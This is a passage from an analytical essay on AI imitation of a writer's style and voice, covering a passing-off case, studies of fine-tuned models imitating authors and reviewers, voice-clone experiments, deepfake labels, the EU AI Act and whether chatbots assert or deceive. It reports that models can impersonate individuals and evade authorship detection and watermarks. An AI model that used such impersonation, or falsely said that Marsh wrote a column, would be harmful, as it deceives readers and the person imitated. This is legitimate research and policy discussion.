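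Clark produced 22 witnesses who had taken the column for his, including three Conservative MPs. This is impressive evidence, since the MPs presumably knew something about him. But the witnesses came from his own side, and 22 people can't show what share of readers made the same mistake. The judge said he had reached his view of the articles without relying on the witnesses' evidence that they had been deceived. A court has to decide somehow, but his finding about a "substantial number" is one careful person's estimate, rather than a measurement, of how a page would strike people in a hurry.

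The court's order is more informative than the witnesses' evidence because it separates the imitation of Clark's style from the way the newspaper presented it. Bradshaw could go on imitating Clark exactly as before, provided the newspaper made it sufficiently clear that Bradshaw was the author. Hastings promptly announced a column with a title beginning "Not Alan Clark's" and a photograph with the eyes blacked out. In O'Hanlon's report, which is fuller than the case summary, the judge located the fault in the format of the articles. The summary states more broadly that a parody of someone's writing style can amount to passing off.

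The satirists Marks interviewed were alarmed anyway. Ian Hislop, the editor of the satirical magazine *Private Eye*, hoped the damages would be no more than a farthing. Bradshaw asked whether Tony Blair would now sue the impressionist Rory Bremner. These fears seem exaggerated, since the judge had expressly allowed parodies to continue. Marks thought *Private Eye* had little to worry about, because its buyers know they are getting satire.

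A reader of *Private Eye* starts out nearly certain that a politician's diary in its pages is a joke, and a good imitation won't change that. But Clark often wrote for newspapers, so a reader who saw his name and face in the *Standard* had good reason to expect his work. The style only had to be close enough to his that readers didn't change their minds once they started reading. If the prose had been nothing like his, more of them would probably have gone back and read the standfirst.

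Clark's case therefore doesn't show that style alone can deceive people about an author, and it doesn't settle setting C. The pool column has no heading with Marsh's name and no photograph, so anyone applying the ruling to it would have to show that her usual site and the blank byline had much the same effect on readers.

### Telling an imitation from the original

The most direct way to test an imitation is to show people both it and the real thing and ask which is which. Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser did this in *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023). They fine-tuned GPT-3, an early language model, on the writings of Daniel Dennett. They then asked Dennett and the model the same ten philosophical questions, and took four answers to each from the model without picking the best ones.

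Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work tried to pick his answer to each of ten questions from a set of five, the other four written by the model. They succeeded 51% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing and the 80% the researchers had predicted. On two of the questions, the experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's. Readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts, while ordinary participants did little better than chance.

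GPT-3 is an old model, so the result is probably a low estimate of what a fine-tuned model can do now. The participants also knew that exactly one of the answers was genuine, so they were looking for differences that an unsuspecting reader might miss. On the other hand, the experiment gave them Dennett's name, while Marsh's readers in setting C would have to think of a name unprompted. The experts could also judge the answers by their philosophy as well as their prose, so the experiment didn't test style alone.

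### Choosing the better imitation

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, ran a much larger experiment on a different question. They paid 28 writers from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing to imitate 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood, in passages of up to 450 words. For each passage, the writers received 20 samples of the author's work, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what the passage should contain.

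The researchers gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same instructions and samples that the human writers received. They also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors, leaving out the passages they planned to use in the test.

The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then judged the imitations, though no writer judged their own work. They compared a human imitation with a machine imitation without knowing which was which. To judge style, they also saw the author's own passage and chose the imitation that better captured its style. To judge quality, they saw only the two imitations.

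The researchers report the results as odds ratios, where a ratio above 1 means that readers chose the machine's version more often than the human's. For the MFA-trained readers' judgments of style, the ratio was 0.16 when the models worked from instructions and 8.16 after fine-tuning. For general readers, it was 1.06 and 16.65. These ratios exaggerate the gap because they divide the odds of choosing the machine's version by the odds of choosing the human's. A ratio of 8.16 means that MFA-trained readers chose the machine's version about 74% of the time. The table gives the shares for both methods. The researchers reported the shares for fine-tuning, and those for instruction are converted from their odds ratios in the same way.

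| Readers | How the model imitated | Chose the machine for style | Chose the machine for quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFA-trained | Instructions and samples | about 29% | about 27% |
| General | Instructions and samples | about 51% | about 57% |
| MFA-trained | Fine-tuning | 74% | 58% |
| General | Fine-tuning | 80% | 70% |

Fine-tuning the models reversed the MFA-trained readers' judgment. General readers had no clear preference on style when the models worked from instructions, and hardly agreed with one another about it. After fine-tuning, they chose the models' writing four times out of five. All these models are now long out of date, so current ones may well do better with instructions alone.

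The imitations were also cheap, at a median cost of $81 to fine-tune a model on one author and generate 100,000 words. Authors who had published more were no easier to imitate, so twenty years of Marsh's columns would probably be plenty. The researchers also checked for verbatim copying and found that the fine-tuned models didn't get their results by reproducing long stretches of the books.

The readers chose the closer of two imitations of Atwood. Nobody asked them whether she had written either one, so the result doesn't show that 80% of readers would take the machine's passage for hers. The winner of a newspaper competition for imitations of Marsh may be much better than the runner-up and still fool nobody who reads her regularly, and a losing entry may still be good enough to pass as hers. The experiment shows that a fine-tuned model can imitate a writer better than trained humans working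 from samples. To find out whether the model can pass for the writer, researchers would have to include the genuine passage among the choices, as the Dennett study did.

Judgments of quality are even weaker evidence of whether readers believe that the named author wrote a passage. Readers might prefer the machine's passage because it is clearer or more moving than the author's usual work, which would be a reason to doubt that the author wrote it. A companion paper, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), analysed the reasons readers gave. General readers tended to praise flow and clarity, while expert readers discussed narrative voice, imagery and syntax. Someone who likes a column because it is easy to follow isn't relying on evidence about who wrote it.

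The experiment gives more direct evidence about whether readers believe a human wrote the text. Pangram, a program for detecting AI writing, flagged 97% of the passages that models wrote from instructions but only 3% of those from fine-tuned models. When Chakrabarty and Dhillon told expert judges that they had preferred machine writing, many said they could no longer confidently tell good AI prose from human prose. These judges were professionally trained writers who had read the passages closely, so a newspaper reader who isn't looking for AI writing is unlikely to do better.

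### Imitating people who aren't famous

Models may imitate Atwood partly because their training data includes her books and a great deal of writing about them. Most people who might be impersonated have left far less text. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) tested six models on 100 people who had reviewed products on Amazon.

The researchers gave each model three reviews by one person, about 2,100 words in total, and asked for a new review of 600 to 900 words about a different kind of product. They used a simple prompt, like one an untrained fraudster might type, and a second prompt that gave more guidance on style and forbade copying sentences or phrases. The six models produced 2,400 reviews in all.

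Software judged the imitations by turning each review into a set of numbers representing the writer's habits and measuring the distance between sets. Across the wider collection, two reviews by the same person were on average 0.197 apart, and two by different people were 0.371 apart. Gupta and Ishihara counted an imitation as successful if it fell within 0.265 of the real person's reviews, the cut-off that best separated same-person pairs from different-person pairs.

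Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 32.5% of the time, Claude Opus 2.5%, and Grok 4.1 Fast 1.5%. GPT 5.2, GPT 5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 never succeeded. The more detailed request made little difference for most models.

Even Gemini's result is less impressive than it looks, because Gemini copied from the samples. Its reviews contained 743 sentences that exactly matched sentences in the samples when it was given the simple request, and 690 when the request forbade copying. The figure for the human reviewers, who naturally repeat themselves from one review to the next, was 58. Sometimes Gemini kept a reviewer's joke and changed only the product. One reviewer had wondered, in capitals, why a certain brand hadn't come to mind before buying a Proctor-Silex appliance. Gemini reused the sentence almost word for word but replaced the brand with an "off-brand torture device".

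Copying of this kind is weak evidence that a model has learned someone's style, but it could still deceive readers. If the pool column contained three sentences from Marsh's old columns with "library" changed to "swimming pool", a regular reader might find them familiar, though one who remembered the originals would be suspicious. Most of the other models repeated the reviewers' phrases less than the reviewers did themselves. People have favorite expressions, so a model that avoids them may sound less like the person than one that copies a few.

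For five of the six models, the easiest reviewers to imitate were those who wrote most consistently from one review to the next. Having an unusual style made no consistent difference. This suggests that Marsh, who nearly always ends on what something cost, would be easier to imitate than a less consistent writer. The success rates would probably be lower for people in general, because Gupta and Ishihara chose the 100 most consistent reviewers from more than 2,000.

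The failed imitations might still fool human readers. Gupta and Ishihara say that deceiving an ordinary person may be much easier than getting past software that compares hundreds of small habits. They also tested simple requests, in December 2025 and January 2026. They cite an earlier study in which a more determined attack on authorship software, using openly available models, succeeded in up to 78% of impersonation attempts.

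The share of other people's columns that "match" Marsh therefore depends on who is judging. For someone who has read her twice and remembers the lists, almost any machine imitation will match, and the figure could quickly rise to 40%. For forensic software, or an editor who has handled her copy for years, most imitations may still look wrong, and the figure might stay near 4%. The people most likely to be fooled may be those who know her work a little. Readers who know it thoroughly have some protection, though the Dennett experts' 51% suggests that it is limited.

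In many actual frauds, people don't have to work out the supposed author's name from the style. Gupta and Ishihara mention the cases of Danielle Jones and Jenny Nicholl, in which the perpetrators sent text messages in their victims' styles to mislead investigators. A text message normally shows who sent it, so, as with Clark's photograph, the name came first and the style only had to seem consistent with it.

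### Cloned voices

A voice seems likely to identify someone more reliably than prose does, as suggested in the previous section. In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) measured how often people take a cloned voice for the person it copies. They used a commercial text-to-speech system to clone the voices of 100 American public figures, whose recordings came from interviews and podcasts. In each trial, a listener heard two recordings, averaging about twelve seconds each, and said whether the same person was speaking in both. The full data set contains 124,876 judgments by 1,290 listeners, including many of voices that blended two speakers. The table shows the results for the unblended voices.

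| What listeners heard after a real recording of a speaker | Listeners who said "same speaker" |
|---|---|
| Another part of the same recording | 91% |
| A different recording of the same speaker | 69% |
| An AI clone of the same speaker | 59% |
| A real recording of someone else | 26% |
| An AI clone of someone else | 27% |

The "someone else" always had the same gender, a similar age and a similar regional or ethnic accent, so these comparisons were harder than ones between randomly chosen voices.

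The 59% for clones is only ten points below the 69% for real recordings. People don't always recognise that two genuine recordings come from the same person, because everyone sounds different when tired or amused, or in a different room. The clones got roughly three-quarters of the way from sounding like a similar stranger to sounding like the speaker. For about a quarter of the clones, though, most listeners thought they were hearing a different person, so the system evidently copied some voices much better than others.

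The calculation used for Marsh's columns also works with these numbers. Listeners think that two recordings match in 69% of genuine pairs and 26% of pairs with a similar stranger, so a perceived match is some evidence that the same person is speaking, with a ratio of about 2.7 to 1. If the alternative is a clone, the figures are 69% and 59%, and the ratio is less than 1.2 to 1. A listener who wonders whether a recording is Marsh or a clone of her therefore learns almost nothing from the resemblance.

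Tang and Groh asked listeners only whether two voices matched, not whether they believed a named person had spoken. In 78% of the judgments, the listener hadn't correctly identified the first speaker, and most were comparing two strangers. Earlier research that Tang and Groh summarise found that people are better at recognising a voice across different recordings if they know it. They may not be better at detecting a clone, because knowing a voice can also lead a listener to mistake an imitation for the real person, as happened with Bette Midler's imitator.

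A clone may also lose the features of a voice that people who know the speaker notice most. *Acoustic and perceptual differences between standard and accented speech* (2026) compared original recordings with clones of speakers with and without strong accents. Listeners rated the clones of accented speakers as less like the originals but easier to understand, apparently because the software had smoothed out the accent. If Marsh has a strong regional accent, her sister might notice at once that something was wrong, while a radio audience might just find her unusually clear.

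Whether they noticed would depend on what else they knew. Someone who phones Marsh's editor in a cloned voice will probably begin with "It's Ada", and may call at the time she usually files her column. The editor then has a name and a reason to expect her before hearing more than two words, and can easily put a slightly odd vowel down to a bad line.

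## Does a label remove the deception?

Readers who see "A parody of Ada Marsh" above the pool column don't have to work out from the prose whether she wrote it. A simple argument for labels is that a forgery depends on a false claim about origin. A truthful label replaces that claim with a true one, leaving an open imitation, or pastiche. Radu Albala turned the Caragiale ending from a forgery into a pastiche just by admitting that he had written it.

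The argument is right about the publisher, who stops making a false claim once the column is labeled. It is less reliable about readers. A true label helps them only if they notice it, if it corrects the specific belief they got wrong, and if it is still attached when they find the column elsewhere.

### What each label corrects

Suppose the editor in setting B tries three other labels in place of "A parody of Ada Marsh".

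Readers who see the label "AI-generated" learn that a machine produced the sentences, but not that Marsh had nothing to do with them. A regular reader who recognises the lists might wrongly conclude from the label that she has started using a model and stands by the result, as a minister stands by a speechwriter's draft.

The label "in the style of Ada Marsh" rules her out as the author, because people don't describe their own columns that way. But readers will probably picture a human imitator, and they may assume the imitator copied her opinions as well as her lists.

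"Not written or approved by Ada Marsh" is the label that helps Marsh most, since it also addresses part of her complaint that the column makes her appear to take sides. Readers still can't tell what she thinks about the pool, because she could favour the sale without having seen the column. They can also still assume that a person wrote the column.

| Label | "Marsh made it" | "Marsh holds these views" | "A human made it" |
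|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | Not corrected | Not corrected | Corrected |
| In the style of Ada Marsh | Corrected | Not corrected | Not corrected |
| Not written or approved by Ada Marsh | Corrected | Partly corrected | Not corrected |

A complete label might read, "An AI model wrote this parody. Ada Marsh had no part in it and has never written about the pool." At twenty words, it seems short enough for a 700-word column.

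Official labels deal mainly with the last column of the table. The European Union's AI Act now requires publishers to label some AI-made material, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) offers them three free icons built around the letters "AI". One adds the word "generated", one adds "modified", and the third has no extra word. None of them mentions the person imitated. In user tests across several member states, people noticed all the designs easily, but the versions with an added word were significantly more noticeable and clearer. The code gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, so it is hard to tell how large the difference was.

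### Labels that readers miss

The *Evening Standard* named the real author of its Alan Clark parody every week and still lost in court. Laboratory studies tend to underestimate how often readers miss a label because they put it where participants can hardly avoid it.

Attention is limited, even among paid participants. In the first two of three experiments in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) paid people to watch a one-minute video and answer questions about it. About one in seven of those who finished failed a simple attention check. The researchers rightly excluded them from the analysis, but a newspaper's audience still includes inattentive readers.

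In its guidelines on the labelling rules, the European Commission (2026) says that a label doesn't count as clear if people can easily overlook it under normal conditions, for instance because it is in the terms of use or under several layers of menus. For text, the code suggests putting the label near the headline. That seems right, since people who skim are most likely to read the headline.

More labels won't necessarily help. When Meta signed the code, it warned that a growing array of labels could overwhelm people, as PPC Land's *Meta faces 3 turnover fines in 5 days* (2026) reports. Meta has an interest in fewer rules, but the worry is reasonable. If every lightly edited photograph carries an "AI" icon, people may stop looking at the icon, even when it appears on a fake Marsh.

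### When a label changes one belief but not another

A reader who notices a label still has to believe it. According to PsyPost's *Experiment reveals limited ability to spot deepfakes even with prior warnings*, Andrew Lewis and colleagues recruited 1,093 UK residents to test whether people are better at spotting deepfakes when told that at least one of the videos is altered. The resulting paper, *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, concludes that a warning doesn't enable people to find the flaws for themselves by looking more closely. They have to trust whoever applied the label, and if they don't, they may dismiss it as biased. Readers will therefore be more likely to believe a parody label from Marsh's own newspaper than one from a rival.

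Clark and Lewandowsky studied what happens after people accept the warning. In their first two experiments, with 175 and 275 participants in the United States, people watched what looked like secret footage of a fictional local official, John Carter, admitting in a bar that he had taken a bribe. In the deepfake version, software had swapped one actor's face for another's. Some participants first saw a warning that this video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video", while others saw a general reminder that deepfakes exist. A control group watched a real version in which the noise of a slot machine drowned out the confession.

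Participants then rated whether Carter was guilty and whether the video was a deepfake, from −3 ("definitely not") to +3 ("definitely yes"), with 0 meaning "impossible to say". The table gives the averages from the second experiment.

| Video and warning | Carter is guilty | The video is a deepfake |
|---|---|---|
| Confession drowned out, no warning | −0.29 | 0.00 |
| Deepfake, no warning | 2.14 | 0.27 |
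| Deepfake, general warning | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| Deepfake, specific warning | 0.62 | 1.88 |
| Real video, no warning | 2.18 | 0.33 |
| Real video, general warning | 1.49 | −0.18 |
| Real video, specific warning | 1.29 | 0.97 |

The specific warning removed about 63% of the deepfake's effect on judgments of guilt. Even with that warning, those judgments were 0.60 standard deviations above the control group's (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 1.05). The equivalent figure in the first experiment was 0.96. Some participants who said they knew the video was fake relied on it anyway.

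The general warning reduced judgments of guilt almost as much as the specific warning did, without making people any more likely to think the video was fake. So a warning can change how much a video influences people without changing their belief about its origin. The general warning may simply have made people cautious, since it also lowered the guilt ratings for the real video. Each group had only 34 to 48 people, so the exact sizes of these differences are uncertain.

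A third experiment, with 223 people in the UK, used a fictional vegan influencer who confessed to eating meat. Participants who saw the deepfake with a specific warning gave an average of 1.04 when asked whether someone had really seen her eating a burger. Every group saw the confession, so the experiment can't show how much of the video's effect the warning removed.

Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge a serious problem with reading these results as a failure of labels. Participants were judging characters in a fictional story, and the video was nearly all they had to go on. They may have treated it as a clue to the plot, just as people watching a murder mystery use what a character says to judge whether he is guilty, even though they know he is played by an actor.

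Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, gave people more information. Their 1,250 UK participants read a briefing of about 400 words on a hit-and-run accident, including statements from several people. All except a control group then watched a deepfake video of a witness accusing a local politician of being the driver. Half of the viewers first saw a warning that the video had been flagged as a deepfake and that its content was therefore likely to be false.

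The warning accounted for about 27% of the variation in whether people thought the video was fake, but only about 13% of the variation in how guilty they thought the politician was (partial eta squared, which leaves out variation due to the experiment's other factors). Participants who saw the warning still rated the politician guiltier than the control group did.

Part of that remaining difference may come from the scoring. The guilt score included written answers, and someone who wrote that there were unconfirmed claims about a politician scored higher than someone who didn't mention him. But for people who had seen the warning, that answer accurately summarized what they knew. The control group had never heard the accusation and had no reason to bring it up.

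The evidence about reputation is more worrying for the person imitated. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes experiments in which fact-checks made viewers less likely to believe that fake footage of politicians was real, but didn't repair the damage to how viewers felt about the politicians. The damage had mostly faded by the end of the week, but an election could come sooner than that, and people outside a laboratory might see the clip again.

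Labels on text have similarly mixed effects. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that putting an AI label on a text about a policy made people rate the text as less accurate and made them less interested in the policy, but had no statistically significant effect on whether they supported it. Whether the text argued for one side or presented both also made no significant difference.

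Not all of this is deception that survived the label. A confession is evidence only if the person really made it, so anyone who knows that Carter's confession is fake should ignore it. An argument doesn't depend on its author in this way. If the pool column includes a true point, such as that the town could run a free bus to a better pool for half the money, readers can reasonably be persuaded by it even though they know a machine wrote it. The label only needs to undo the effect of the parts that depend on who is speaking, such as the memory of learning to swim there in 1974 or the impression that Ada Marsh, of all people, wants to sell.

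Labels can also mislead people into thinking that something real is fake. When Clark and Lewandowsky falsely told participants in the second experiment that the real video was a deepfake, many evidently believed it, as the last row of the table shows. They found no such effect in the third experiment. Still, someone who wanted to discredit one of Marsh's real columns could try putting an AI label on it.

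### Labels that get lost in copying

A reader who likes the parody may send a friend three paragraphs of it without the heading that labels it as parody. Even if the reader didn't mean to deceive anyone, the friend is then in much the same position as a reader in setting C.

Publishers can make this less likely where the label can be part of the work. Under the European Commission's code, signatories should show the icon at the start of a deepfake video, after every interruption, and at regular intervals where possible, partly because people take screenshots and share clips. They should also repeat the spoken disclaimer in long audio. Written text has no real equivalent, because a label above the headline isn't part of the sentences people copy. Under the Commission's guidelines, publishers also aren't expected to plan for copying by third parties beyond the audience they could reasonably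 foresee.

Two kinds of signal that software can read may last longer. The first is signed metadata, a record inside a file stating that AI made or altered the content. A digital signature shows whether anyone has tampered with the record. But a screenshot doesn't include the record, and many platforms strip metadata. Plain text can't carry signed metadata, according to the code.

The second is a watermark, a pattern in the content itself that people don't notice. A model can watermark text by slightly favouring certain words where several would do equally well, creating a pattern that software can later detect. The code requires a watermark in plain text longer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, and exempts very short text. Because a watermark may be less reliable at that length than in a very long text, the code lets companies restrict access to the detector to verified experts. The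 pool column is long enough to carry a watermark, but its best paragraph alone may not be. Rewriting or translating the column can also destroy the pattern.

Companies often combine provenance records with watermarks. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) describes Google's support for C2PA, an industry standard for provenance records, alongside its own watermark, SynthID. This makes sense for pictures and sound, where the watermark may survive a screenshot that loses the metadata.

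However, according to the guidelines, these marks give information on how content came about, "not on who created the content". If Marsh asked a model for a draft and approved it, her column could carry the same watermark as a forged one. A perfect detector would identify both as machine-made but wouldn't show which one she had agreed to.

The writing itself can also contain cues. A column that ends on the price of a single verruca sock is probably a joke, and it's still a joke when copied. Exaggeration is therefore the most durable signal, but also the easiest to misread. It doesn't work for people who don't know how Marsh normally ends a column. It is also lost if someone quotes only the sensible paragraph about heating bills. A model that imitates her very closely will leave the exaggeration out unless the user asks for it.

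### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Under Article 50, providers, who supply AI systems, must make sure that software can recognise the output as machine-made. Deployers, who use the systems professionally, must put a visible or audible label on deepfakes and some published text. They can't rely on the provider's hidden marks for this. A fan who posts an imitation of Marsh as a hobby isn't a deployer in this sense, so they have no duty to label it.

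The duties took effect on 2 August 2026, as the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) confirms. Providers of generative systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add the marks. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for small companies.

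The code of practice is voluntary, but following it is the easiest way to show compliance. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, according to the European Commission's *Strong backing for Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content* (2026). Signatories to the section on marking include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

The Act defines a deepfake as AI-made or AI-altered image, audio or video that resembles a real person, thing, place or event and that someone could wrongly take to be genuine or true. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the deployer doesn't have to intend to mislead anyone. Intention doesn't matter in the Pelham test for pastiche either, but that test is based on a person who knows the earlier work. Under the guidelines, deployers should consider everyone they can expect to reach, including children, elderly people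 and others who may be easier to fool. The guidelines' approach is better for judging honesty.

The deployer of a deepfake has a lighter duty when the deepfake is part of an "evidently" artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work. The deployer must still disclose it, but in a way that doesn't spoil the work. The nature of the work has to be evident to the audience from cues such as irony and exaggeration, from where it appears, or from what people expect there. The ordinary duty applies if the audience could be in doubt, or if the deepfake both informs and entertains.

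The Commission's examples of deepfakes subject to the lighter duty include AI-generated music "resembling the individual style of existing artists". Musical style can therefore help make something a deepfake. This doesn't extend to prose style, because the definition doesn't cover text.

Under a separate rule for text, deployers must label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. This includes text about local matters and text that expresses opinions. They don't need a label if a person has checked the facts and reviewed the substance of the text, not just its spelling, and somebody holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

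Applied to the pool column, the rule has some odd results:

- In setting A, the publisher's duty doesn't arise, because a reply that only one user can see isn't published. The provider still has to mark it.
- In setting B, the answer depends on how serious the parody is. Fantasy novels fall outside the rule, and a column about verruca socks probably does too. A parody that makes a real case for the sale may fall inside it, and the lighter duty for satire covers only deepfakes.
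- In setting C, an editor who checks the facts and takes responsibility can publish the column without any label, even if half the readers credit Marsh.
- In setting D, Article 50 does nothing about the false byline. If no editor reviewed the column, it would need an AI label, and readers would see "AI-generated" above "by Ada Marsh" and conclude that she had used a model.

Other laws, such as those on false attribution, still apply in C and D. Article 50 deals with the belief that a human made something, so it is a poor guide to whether readers are wrong about which human made it.

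If the site instead published the column as audio in Marsh's cloned voice, the recording would need a spoken disclaimer at the beginning, unless it was clearly satire. In that case, a notice next to the player could be enough.

### Whether compulsory labels spoil parody

Some parodies depend on fooling people for a moment, and a label can ruin the joke by explaining it in advance. Charles Wuorinen's "Anonymous of Greenwich" would have been less fun with a label on the score. An AI label can also make people undervalue good work, as it did in Haverals and Martin's experiment.

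The lighter duty still leaves a good deal of freedom, which partly answers the objection. Under the European Commission's code, an exhibition can put the disclosure in a leaflet or on the ticket, and a website can put it beside the video. Much open parody already tells its audience that it is an imitation, as Proust did in the title of his book. The code requires disclosure no later than the audience's first exposure to the deepfake, yet it also lists end credits as an example of where the disclosure can go. If end credits are enough, viewers could watch a film for ninety minutes before learning that it contains a deepfake. That seems fair in a cinema, where most people stay to the end, but not online, where many stop watching after ten seconds.

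A label will still weaken some works, because they need an audience that doesn't know they are imitations. How much this matters depends on what happens to people who never find out. Wuorinen's wedding guests had nothing to lose, and a private wedding present wouldn't need a label under Article 50 anyway. People about to vote on the swimming pool have more at stake, and it is hard to see why they should stay misinformed to make a joke funnier.

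The disclosure can also be part of the joke, as when the *Evening Standard* renamed its column "Not Alan Clark's". The pool column could begin, "Ada Marsh has not written about the swimming pool, so a machine has had to." Anyone who copied the opening paragraph would then copy the disclosure too.

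## Who deceives when a model writes and a person publishes?

Suppose the pool column appears unsigned on Marsh's usual site. A man assumes she wrote it and votes to sell the pool because she seems to want it sold. He is wrong about who wrote it, but it is hard to say who deceived him. The user who asked for the imitation knew what it was, and the model wrote it for that user and had no contact with the voter.

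*Mimetic AI Systems* (Bukingolts, 2025), a paper on AI that impersonates people, distinguishes the operator who uses the system, the target whose characteristics it imitates, and the audience. An imitation is "contained" if only the operator sees it and "uncontained" once other people do. The text is the same in all four settings, but only Setting A is contained. Bukingolts defines the operator as the person who both uses the system and distributes the result. With the pool column, however, one person could ask for the text as a joke and another could post it, and the first might never find out.

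### Uttering, composing and standing behind the words

In *Footing* (1979), the sociologist Erving Goffman divided the idea of a speaker into three roles. The animator utters the words, the author composes them, and the principal is the person whose position they express. One person usually fills all three. But when a press officer reads out a statement that a speechwriter drafted for a minister, the press officer is the animator, the speechwriter the author, and the minister the principal.

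The table applies these roles to the pool column, counting a website as an animator because it puts the words in front of readers.

| Setting | Animator | Author | Principal, as readers see it | Actual principal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Chat reply on request | The model | The model | Nobody | Nobody |
| B. Labelled parody | The site | The model | The parodist, who is mocking Marsh | Whoever posted it, at most |
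| C. Unsigned, on her usual site | The site | The model | Marsh | Nobody, unless the editor agrees with it |
| D. Under her byline | The site | The model | Marsh | Nobody, unless the editor agrees with it |

In C and D, readers are wrong about both the author and the principal, but only the mistake about the principal could change a vote.

Goffman's scheme helps describe the readers' mistake, but it doesn't identify the deceiver. An editor who adds Marsh's byline may not have written a word of the column or have any opinion about swimming pools, but still leads readers to assign the roles wrongly. It therefore seems best to identify the deceiver by asking who controlled the frame. That is usually the person who published the column, but it can also be the AI company if its product puts a real person's name next to the model's words.

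### Whether a model can assert anything

The model could still be a second deceiver, if models can deceive. Murray Shanahan and colleagues argue in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) that everything a chatbot produces is best understood as role play, with no true voice underneath. On this view, a model that switches from playing a helpful assistant to playing Marsh for 700 words has only changed roles.

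They use this idea to sort false statements without attributing beliefs to the model. People say false things because they are mistaken, because they want to deceive, or because they make things up, and chatbots do something comparable in each case. A model trained before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup may answer that France are the champions. This resembles an honest mistake, but the model doesn't literally believe its answer. It is playing a knowledgeable assistant with old information. A model playing a deceiver can behave much as a human deceiver would, though it has no literal intention to deceive.

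This works less well for the pool column. Marsh is presumably a candid columnist, so a model that plays her well is playing an honest character. The voter is still deceived, because his mistake came from where the column appeared, not from the character the model played.

In *AI Assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) set two requirements for assertion. The speaker's outputs must have the function of describing how things are, and the people it deals with must be able to sanction it for getting things wrong. They think that some models trained for accuracy may meet the first requirement but not the second. A columnist who makes things up can lose her readers' trust and her job, but it is hard to think of a comparable sanction that a reader could impose on a model. However, Butlin and Viebahn also point out that people can use AI to produce "proxy assertions", which count as assertions by the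 person for whom the system produces them.

Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, take the opposite thesis more seriously. They argue that there are good reasons to think current chatbots assert things, but also weighty objections. They reject the suggestions that chatbots speak only as someone's proxy and that users merely pretend the chatbot is asserting something. They propose a middle category instead, "proto-assertion", based on how children come to make assertions. A small child who says there is a dog in the garden is doing more than making noises, but nobody holds the child to the claim as they would an adult.

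This dispute matters less for the pool column itself than for what the model says outside the performance. In setting A the user has asked for a performance, so even if models can assert, this model hasn't asserted that the town should sell. But if the user asks, "Did she really write this?" and the model answers yes, the dispute bears on whether the model has lied or only produced a false sentence.

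Accounts of deception that don't require intention avoid that question, but they don't easily account for the voter. On the functional account, the column in setting A isn't deceptive, because its function is to please a user who knows what it is. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) measures deception from the dialogue itself. One model tries to complete a task, such as negotiating a price, by talking with a second model that hasn't been told to be suspicious. Another model scores the transcript for deception. This is a sensible way to study negotiation, but a similar test of setting A would probably find nothing, since the only listener in the transcript knows the truth. Researchers would have to follow the column to its readers to detect the deception in setting C.

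### What holds whichever side is right

The byline in setting D is the editor's own statement, so an editor who knows it is false is lying, whether or not models can assert anything. The same is true of a user who posts the column under Marsh's name. Neither can shift the blame by saying that the model wrote the column, since the lie is the claim about who wrote it.

Courts have also held companies responsible for their chatbots without deciding whether chatbots make assertions. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to give a customer a partial refund (UTS, 2024). The tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and saw no reason why customers should know that one part of the site was more reliable than another.

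A German court reached a similar result on 12 May 2026. Eckert's *Liability for AI* (2026) reports that a cosmetic surgery clinic's chatbot had described the clinic's two managing directors as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, a title neither held. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm ordered the clinic to stop, but the judgment was not yet final when Eckert wrote. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reports that the court rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third party. The law firm sees the two cases as an early sign that judges will treat a chatbot's statements like any other text on a company's website.

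Both companies had used chatbots to answer customers' questions about the companies' own business. The rulings therefore support holding an AI company responsible if its chatbot claims to be Ada Marsh. They don't show that the company is responsible for what a user later does with a column that the model presented as an imitation.

Whether anyone can blame the model itself depends on whether chatbots make assertions. If they don't, as Butlin and Viebahn argue, saying "the model lied" is a mistake that is convenient for whoever deployed it. If they do, a false answer about who wrote the column may be wrongdoing by the model as well as the company, but that wouldn't excuse anyone else involved.

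A site is harder to judge if its software came to produce Marsh's style without anyone choosing it, but the owner still set up the software, can switch it off and collects the advertising money. The owner may only have been careless until Marsh writes to complain. If the columns continue unchanged after her letter, the owner is knowingly letting readers mistake them for hers.

### When the supplier shares the blame

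In the 1980s, the English painter John Myatt advertised "genuine fakes" in *Private Eye*. His customers knew what they were buying. One of them, John Drewe, later told Myatt that an auction house had mistaken one of Myatt's pictures for a real work by the Cubist Albert Gleizes. Drewe offered him a share of the money. Myatt accepted and kept painting for Drewe for years. In 1999 a London court sent both men to prison.

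Myatt's first Gleizes was no more deceptive as an object than his later pictures. But when he sold it to Drewe, he was an honest copyist who did not know what Drewe was doing. Once he knew and took the money, he was a partner in the fraud.

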